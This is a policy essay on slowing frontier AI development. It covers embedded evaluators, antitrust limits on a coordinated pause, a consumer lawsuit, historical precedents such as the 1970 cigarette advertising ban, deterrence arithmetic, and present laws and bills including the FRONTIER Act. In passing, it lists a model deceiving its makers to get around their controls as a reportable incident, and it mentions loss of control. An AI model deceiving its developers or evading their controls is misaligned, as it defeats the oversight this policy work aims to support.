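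OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and training data. Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

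The terms for Apollo Research show the friction over what assessors may disclose. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

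Any pacing agreement would need evaluators inside the companies to check compliance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Similarly, a company could breach a pacing agreement by training a forbidden model and using it internally for months, and outsiders who tested only its public products would not notice.

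The present arrangements are designed to find dangerous behaviour, not to check the pace of development. At OpenAI, METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. An inspector with deep access to one run can learn a good deal about the model it produces, but can't tell whether the company has another run in progress. To check pace, the inspector needs a complete list of the company's computing power and what it is being used for, even without much detail about each item.

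The evaluator also needs to report quickly. The lead changes hands so often that a breach reported only at the end of a four-month assessment could already have decided the contest. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests one solution. If both companies allowed it, METR could send each a simple notice of whether the other was keeping to a limit, without passing on any technical secrets. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in development decisions, and for now each company decides how much weight to give them.

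### Why a slowdown may be illegal

The more effective an agreement between developers is, the more it resembles what antitrust law forbids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only when the restraint comes from an agreement. If Anthropic pauses because its managers are frightened, and OpenAI then pauses for its own reasons, neither has broken Section 1. If each pauses because the other has promised to, they have an agreement, even if nobody has signed a document.

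A court would next decide which standard to apply to the agreement. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se* and condemn them without hearing any justification. A promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products looks like an agreement to restrict output, so the companies might never get to justify it.

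The developers would have some hope of escaping the *per se* rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an agreement among American universities that limited televised football, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some restraints. Developers could argue that safe AI likewise can't exist without coordination. But the universities lost even under that more lenient rule, and the developers would face a further obstacle under it.

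That obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and a court wouldn't let an industry argue that its own competition was too dangerous. Felstead thinks that frontier AI may deserve different treatment because a catastrophe would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. Competition gives a seller reason to protect its customers from a bad product, but much less reason to protect strangers. No court has yet accepted that distinction for AI, so a company's lawyers can't rely on it.

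The government has sued over an alleged agreement to slow innovation before. In January 1969, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls. The companies settled that year through a consent decree, a negotiated court order that barred such agreements without an admission of guilt. The carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying one that might endanger it. Even so, the case shows that the government may treat slower innovation as a restraint on competition in itself. It also suggests a risk that companies that stopped competing on capability under a pacing agreement would feel less pressure to compete on safety too.

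The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture face only actual damages if they lose, instead of the usual triple damages. Developers could use the Act to pool their research on controlling models, but it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would. Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial.

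Antitrust law can weaken an agreement to slow down even if nobody sues. To solve a commitment problem, the parties need a penalty that a violator can't avoid, and companies normally create one by signing a contract. But American courts generally won't enforce a contract that violates the Sherman Act, so a developer that broke an illegal agreement to slow down could keep its gains. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defection, would also prove an illegal agreement.

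One version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme might fare better. Each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses, so the companies would make no direct promises to each other. Felstead finds this more defensible than a formal pact, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs subscribe to the companies' chatbots and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth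 less. They accept that AI should slow down for safety's sake, but they object to private companies deciding how.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and contains no leaked documents. Amodei wrote that some coordination would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

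The weak point in the antitrust claim is whether the companies agreed to slow down at all. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals often behave alike for their own reasons. Altman's answer can be read as a promise to work on safety, with no commitment about speed. The burst of flagship releases in November also makes it hard to show that the companies restricted anything.

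If the developers did slow down together, a lawsuit of this kind would become much more dangerous. The main danger may be a court order against the agreement, which would end the slowdown, perhaps just when the companies thought it mattered most. As for damages, suppose ten million American subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a year-long slowdown made the service worth 5% less. Their loss would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled, which companies of this size could pay. Business customers could claim more.

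### An exemption, or a licence for a cartel

Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by early October companies had gone further and approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Speaking for himself, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks they want barriers that would protect them from newcomers.

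The Justice Department has been more welcoming but hasn't offered an exemption. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration. His successor, Stanley Woodward, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety, and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes two officials from the previous administration who also see no need for new law. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's post, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security requires no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing laws deal with dangerous products. Miller agrees that companies have more room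 for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and Lehane said OpenAI didn't need a waiver to talk about safety with its rivals.

These arguments are persuasive about sharing information. In 2014 the two agencies announced that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and a warning about dangerous model behaviour is similar. But Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing. It advises companies that collaborate to keep making their own decisions independently, and a company that enters a binding pacing agreement gives up some of that independence. Felstead's claim that a pause needs new legal protection is therefore compatible with Kanter's claim that ordinary safety work doesn't.

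The objection that an antitrust exemption would license a cartel is harder to answer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The game theory supports their suspicion. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from joint restraint if it averted a catastrophe, but also if it only saved them money on training runs and let them stop cutting prices. Because they would gain either way, their support for a slowdown isn't evidence of danger.

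The planned standards body raises the same suspicion. According to 李, some people in the industry fear it will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-weight models. However, Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face its first assessments. Leaving them out spares them the burden, but it also leaves strong rivals free to overtake the companies that take part. Including them would do more to stop the race, though it would make the body look more like a cartel.

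Felstead accepts that people are right to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, and he opposes any general exemption for AI companies. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. These could include a government official at every meeting, published decisions, the same thresholds for newcomers as for incumbents, and an expiry date. The exemption could cover only limits on dangerous capabilities, so that the companies still had to compete on price and service. A group that wanted only higher profits would find this much less attractive, so a group's willingness to accept the conditions would be better evidence of its motives than an essay would be.

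The agencies can't provide all of that protection. They could issue guidance, or the Justice Department could review a specific plan and say whether it intended to challenge it. Neither would stop customers from suing, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Only Congress could bar those lawsuits. The president is unlikely to press for such a law, having called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

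An exemption would also leave the commitment problem unsolved, though it would give the companies better tools for dealing with it. They could sign an enforceable contract and each deposit money that a violator would forfeit. The deposit would have to be larger than the gain from cheating, and larger still if inspectors missed some breaches. The companies might be able to raise enough to deter a breach that only brought a successful product to market sooner, but no deposit would be large enough if recursive self-improvement could turn the breach into a permanent lead.

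Felstead's preferred solution is a statute obliging developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. This would need no exemption, because a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than taking part in a conspiracy. In June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a statute.

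## What can a law do that a private agreement cannot?

A statute that told developers when to stop would protect them from antitrust suits and also spare each of them from having to guess what the others will do. Ice hockey offers a simple example. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes a professional player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but went without one because the other players did. If the league required helmets, the player said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Many players believed that a helmet made them less effective, so a player who wore one alone gave up an advantage, while a rule would take the same advantage away from everyone. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets almost always favour such a rule when they vote in secret.

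One player's promise to wear a helmet meant little. After a teammate's head injury, Don Awrey of the Boston Bruins announced that he would wear one whatever anyone said, but Schelling remarks that people who watched Boston's games on television knew he still played without it.

Schelling extends the prisoner's dilemma to many players and defines *k* as the smallest number who must hold back for those players to be better off than if everyone raced. Suppose there are five developers. Each one that holds back adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including its own, and each one that races adds 2.5 to its own payoff only. If all five race, each gets 2.5, and if all hold back, each gets 5. If three agree to hold back, they get 3 each, so *k* is 3. But the two outside the agreement get 5.5 each, and any member could raise its own payoff from 3 to 4.5 by leaving and racing. A law that reliably fined each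 racer 2 would make holding back the better choice for all five, including those that would never have signed an agreement.

Those who stay outside an agreement can also ruin it. Schelling's example is whaling, where crews that limit their catch gain nothing, however many they are, if enough others hunt without limit. An agreement between AI developers may likewise depend less on how many companies join than on what the others can do.

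Anthropic's plans suggest that a company may be willing to wait longer if a law makes its rivals wait too. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that could make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The trial may be short because it is the first, but a company that waits alone also gives its rivals time to catch up.

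The race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates what a common rule could achieve. Without one, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival runs an 80% risk of disaster. If the law sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for every developer, the rival can't go below it, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.7 and still win, and the risk falls to 30%. The leader ends up safer than the law requires because the minimum stops its rival from overtaking it by taking less care. This works only if the law covers, and can control, every rival that might overtake the leader.

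### The cigarette makers' offer

The closest American precedent involving so few companies is the ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio. By 1969 the cigarette makers were under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. The FCC had already made stations give free time to anti-smoking messages. That year it voted 6 to 1 to ban cigarette commercials from the air, as Time's *The Rising Battle over Cigarette Advertising* reported, but it wasn't clear that the agency had the power to impose a ban.

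On 22 July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine American cigarette makers were offering to stop advertising on television and radio at the end of the year if the broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case. They asked for antitrust protection because, according to Time's *Tobacco*, they feared that broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials, would accuse them of collusion and sue for triple damages. The broadcasters had proposed to phase out the commercials over three years, and their national association was determined to fight any antitrust exemption.

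Congress solved the problem by banning the commercials itself. President Nixon signed the ban on 1 April 1970, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, and it took effect the following January. Each maker had to stop advertising on air whether or not the others had promised to, so there was no agreement for a broadcaster to challenge. When cigarette makers asked for antitrust immunity again in the 1990s, as part of a national settlement, FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky said one reason to refuse was that Congress could write advertising limits into a law that each company had to obey separately. He acknowledged that the companies might need a private agreement if a court struck the law down for violating freedom of speech.

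The ban ended the commercials, but it is much less clear whether it reduced smoking. When Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, sales dipped and then rose to new highs, Time reported. In the United States, consumption per adult had been falling before the ban and rose slightly in the first years after it. One possible reason is a drop in anti-smoking messages, which the makers had hoped would leave the air along with their commercials. They could also still advertise in newspapers and magazines, and the chairman of American Brands expected the competition to move there.

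The cigarette makers may have gained from the law. Their television campaigns were very expensive and served partly to win smokers from one another, so by stopping together they could save money without losing many customers. Mother Jones claims that Cullman also saw a way to shut out new companies, which could hardly afford to launch a brand without television. According to the same account, the industry's lawyers got a preemption clause into the law, which overrode state rules and which the companies later used as a defence in lawsuits. An industry that asks to be restrained may therefore have other motives. Amodei's outline would not give AI companies the same legal protections, since he would let states pass stricter rules and leave companies liable for harm even when they comply.

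A law limiting AI development would be harder to enforce than the ban on cigarette commercials. Anyone with a television could spot an illegal commercial, but a developer can train a model in private. Breaking the limit might also give a developer a lead that nobody can close, while a cigarette maker that broke the ban might have won some customers for a few weeks. The point at which a model becomes dangerous depends on what other models and defences exist, so it can shift from year to year in a way that the definition of a cigarette commercial did not. Foreign developers could also overtake those bound by the law, a risk that Philip Morris did not face from foreign companies advertising on American television.

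### The four parts of a law

A law to slow a race between AI developers needs rules on whom it covers, what it limits, how officials detect a breach, and what happens to violators. If any one of these rules is weak, the others can become ineffective.

A law has to cover every company that could overtake the rest, but there are few of these. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten companies in the United States that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A law can identify them by their spending, their models' capabilities, or the amount of computation they use in training. Any of these criteria can go out of date as training becomes cheaper.

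Where the race goes next depends on which activities the law limits. If it covers only releases, a company can keep a stronger model to itself and use it for research. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. His November outline would also require companies to assess risks before training models or using them internally, and would let the government block training when a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

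Detecting breaches and punishing them depend on each other. Amodei compares the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. An evaluator who finds a breach at Anthropic or OpenAI can report it but can't punish anyone.

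### When a fine comes too late

A company that cares only about money will obey a limit if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that officials detect a breach, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a forbidden training run would earn a developer $20 billion and officials detect one such run in four. The fine must then be more than $80 billion. If officials can also take away the $20 billion whenever they catch the company, a fine of $60 billion is enough, because the company keeps its gain only when it escapes.

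No fine can take more than a company has. If a developer is worth $500 billion and the chance of detection is one in four, even a fine that bankrupted it would deter only gains below $125 billion. A decisive lead in AI might be worth far more than that, and a court couldn't easily take it away, because the company would already have used the forbidden model to improve its next one and its rivals would have fallen behind. Fines also come only after investigations and appeals. By then the government may depend on the company's systems and hesitate to cripple it, or the model may have caused a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay the fine.

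A law can require a developer to get permission before starting a large training run, so the developer can't profit from the run while lawyers argue about whether it was safe. Officials also have less to prove, since training without permission is a breach even if nothing goes wrong. A developer could still train in secret, so enforcing the rule requires inspectors who can find unreported computing power.

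A stop order limits how long a company can gain from a breach. Suppose a secret run adds a month to a company's lead for every month it continues, and a lead of six months would be decisive. If inspectors find the run after two months, they can stop it and keep it stopped until the others catch up. If they find it after seven months, an order may achieve nothing. For the most dangerous breaches, quick detection matters more than the size of the penalty.

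### Which instruments slow the race?

| Instrument | What a developer must do | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and test results, and report incidents | Makes it more visible |
| Outside audit | Let outsiders test its models and inspect its practices | Makes it more visible, and slows it if a release must wait for the result |
| Licence | Get approval before training, using or releasing a model | Slows it |
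| Stop order | Halt work when a test fails or officials order it | Slows it while the order lasts |
| Limit on computing power | Keep training runs below a set size | Slows it until better methods make up the difference |
| Limit on automated research | Wait before using a new model to build the next | Slows the part driven by AI itself |
| Liability | Pay for the harm its models do | Slows it only if the company expects to pay a lot |

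Disclosure is the easiest of these to pass because it forbids almost nothing. Amodei supported it in 2025 because he thought nobody yet knew which dangers a stricter law should address, and published tests and incident reports would help legislators find out. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. Disclosure could still slow a company that feared how customers or investors would react to a bad report. But companies could also learn from disclosures how close their rivals are, and in Armstrong's model that knowledge can lead teams to take more risks.

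An audit is less reliable when the auditor depends on the company being audited. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Assessors can also depend on developers for money, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A law could let a public body choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that auditors wouldn't risk losing a client by reporting unfavorable findings.

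Licences and stop orders can slow every covered company at once. To get a licence, a developer has to show that a model is safe enough, while a stop order usually requires officials to find a reason to act. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes four versions of a pausing scheme. The last, which the law would require, falls between a licence and a stop order. Because the law would set the trigger for a pause, nobody would have to persuade an official to stop a popular product. But the scheme, like capability checkpoints, would be only as reliable as its tests.

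A limit on automated research would directly restrict recursive self-improvement. If each new model must wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most four rounds of improvement a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait would allow six. The wait would slow developers much more if a round takes a month than if it already takes a year, so it would restrain them most when the danger is greatest. But older models could keep doing research during the wait, and a single round might bring a large advance. Officials would also have to decide how much a model must improve to count as new. Otherwise, companies would divide a large improvement into small ones that never triggered the wait.

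Liability works well for ordinary accidents, where the victim can sue and the developer can afford to pay, but badly for catastrophes. A company worth $500 billion that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay for only a twentieth of the damage, so it has far too little reason to avoid the danger. Mandatory insurance would help with mid-sized disasters, because insurers would charge careless developers more, but no insurer could cover the largest ones.

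### The case for regulation and its critics

Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace AI development, mainly because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In November he added that one company backing out of its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. His outline for regulation has five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that ties progress in capability to progress in safety.

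He still believes that a careful company can influence others by example. He writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those rivals usually become more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that attract staff and are easy to adopt. There is less reason to expect rivals to copy a delay, because a company that delays loses its place in the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he considers the company's own safety standard far too low.

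Some legislators think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

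Other critics suspect that the rules would mainly protect Anthropic. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can afford compliance more easily than newcomers. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* (2026), Sacks said Anthropic's lobbyists wanted to regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, when frontier models use about 10²⁷. A start-up that adapted an open-weight model above that threshold might then face the same rules as Anthropic.

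If Sacks describes the lobbying correctly, this is a good objection to the threshold. A law that covered only models near 10²⁷ would exempt most start-ups, but a company with a more efficient method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. Congress could reduce that risk by letting an agency adjust the threshold, or by also covering any company that spends as much as the leaders. Either way, incumbents would bear the heaviest duties. That may not be enough, because a rule that applies equally to everyone can still hurt newcomers most, as the cigarette ban shows.

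Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. Amodei concedes this, and says Anthropic has seen the problem in its own voluntary rules. He warns that when a company commits to a fixed list of precautions, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the effort while the list omits some of the biggest dangers. A bad statute may last for decades, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy in weeks. He would therefore let licensed private organisations do the testing under government inspection, as an alternative to a state agency. Evaluators with inside access would narrow the gap in knowledge further but not close it, because the staff who design a training run will always understand it before an inspector does.

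A government that can block a model's release also has power over the company that made it. It could approve its friends' models and hold back those of its critics, or threaten delays to win other concessions. Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He would let the government block releases only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help, but appeals would have to be quick, because a developer that won after six months could already have fallen behind its competitors.

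Congress may also struggle to act quickly enough. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes what scholars of regulation call the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. Amodei expects Congress to take several years to act on AI. Even the cigarette ban took more than eight months from the makers' offer to the president's signature, and at the present rate the top AI model would change about five times in that time. Congress could save time later by setting out the powers and penalties once and letting an agency set the thresholds. The AI Futures Project believes the American government could already require companies to slow down with very little preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

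The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority, and the majorities are too small to override a presidential veto.

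## Do present laws and bills limit the pace of development?

As of the start of December 2026, no American or European law sets a limit on how fast a frontier developer can raise its models' capability. Most of the laws in force require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report accidents. Congress has stricter bills before it but has passed none of them. They will all lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

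### The laws in force

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to limiting the pace of development. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard against theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to train or release the model, but Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. Both powers concern the European market, so a company could comply by keeping a model out of Europe while training the next one in the United States.

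California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers unreleased models too. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing one that allows fast development.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it requires developers to report incidents sooner and sets higher fines. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have delayed a release, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the law was finalized.

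| Law | Who is covered | What it limits | How officials find a breach | Sanction | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Sale in the EU, if the Commission steps in | Commission tests, document requests, incident reports | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
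| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Neither training nor release | Published reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Neither training nor release | Incident reports within 72 hours, a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

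Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill lists it, along with the California and New York laws, as one the bill would displace.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the people who check AI companies. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence. Neither bill would have limited the pace of development, though better auditors would make any future limit easier to enforce.

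In 2026, the American government used export controls to stop two frontier models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic had to cut off access to the models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. So the executive branch can already halt a product for almost three weeks without any statute on AI safety, but it has no public standard for when to do so and no duty to treat every developer alike.

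### What a 3% fine is worth

A fine of 3% of revenue is small compared with the companies' valuations. In late September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The same week Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, the largest possible fine would be $2.1 billion, or 0.15% of the valuation. If breaking a rule raised the company's value by that much, the gain would match the fine, even if the Commission were certain to catch it.

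The maximum fine would be lower still, because the AI Act bases it on revenue in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue more than triples in a year, its maximum fine is based on less than a third of its current revenue. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue in 2025 at just over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News, so its maximum fine would be about $600 million.

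These figures are rough. The valuation comes from talks with investors, and a higher valuation isn't cash that the company can spend. A fine would also frighten customers, and an order to withdraw a model from Europe could cost more than the fine. But the deterrence condition in the previous section is still very hard to meet with fines alone. California, for example, would have to prove 14,000 violations at $1 million each to take away $14 billion.

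### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model (Section 8). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. To suspend one, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

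The Secretary could issue a provisional order before any hearing. It would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, but courts could review the order at that stage only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. It would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the company couldn't evade the order by copying its work into a new model.

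The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, which OpenAI could pay for almost four years before it lost 1% of its valuation. Wilful violators also face up to ten years in prison, which would deter executives far more. For a company that obeys, the heavy burden is the order itself, because the two stages can last 135 days, nearly three times as long as the median leading model holds first place.

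Section 8 gives developers a strong incentive to avoid an obvious disaster, but it does little to control the pace of development. An order applies to one named developer, so OpenAI and Google could carry on and overtake Anthropic if the Secretary stopped it. To stop all three, the Secretary would need a separate finding against each. Rapid progress would justify an order only if it created an imminent risk, and by then a race may have gone on for years.

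The other duties rise with a company's size:

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Give a licensed outside verifier continuous access |

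A company has to pass both tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. The Secretary could still suspend its work, but no auditor or verifier would be inside the laboratory to notice the danger. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

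Verifiers would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion of benefits but carries a 10% chance of a $4 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $400 billion, so the model passes. This test compares using the model with not using it, but the case for pacing depends on comparing use now with use a year later, when researchers have made the model safer. If waiting reduced the benefits by $50 billion and halved the risk, the model would still pass today, even though society would have an expected gain of $150 billion from waiting.

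*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, similarly complains that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. Most kinds of reportable incident need not involve harm. A developer would have to report stolen model weights, for example, or a model that deceived its makers to get around their controls. Developers would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Another commentary, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, points to the many jobs of the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have to write the rules, license the verifiers, read the incident reports and advise on emergency orders.

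LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but neither chamber had passed it.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but not the full text. Audits would give officials their first regular view of how much AI research the models do themselves. The audits would not slow that research unless the bill also specified what happens when an auditor finds too much of it.

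### The competing proposals

| Proposal | What it could stop | Who decides | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training, release or internal use of one developer's model | Secretary of Commerce | In committee, with a redraft under way |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use of a dangerous model | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft shown to lawmakers |
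| National AI Charter Act | Release of any high-risk system without approval | Federal officials | Published framework, not a bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced development until a new agency exists | Congress, through the statute | Introduced in both chambers |
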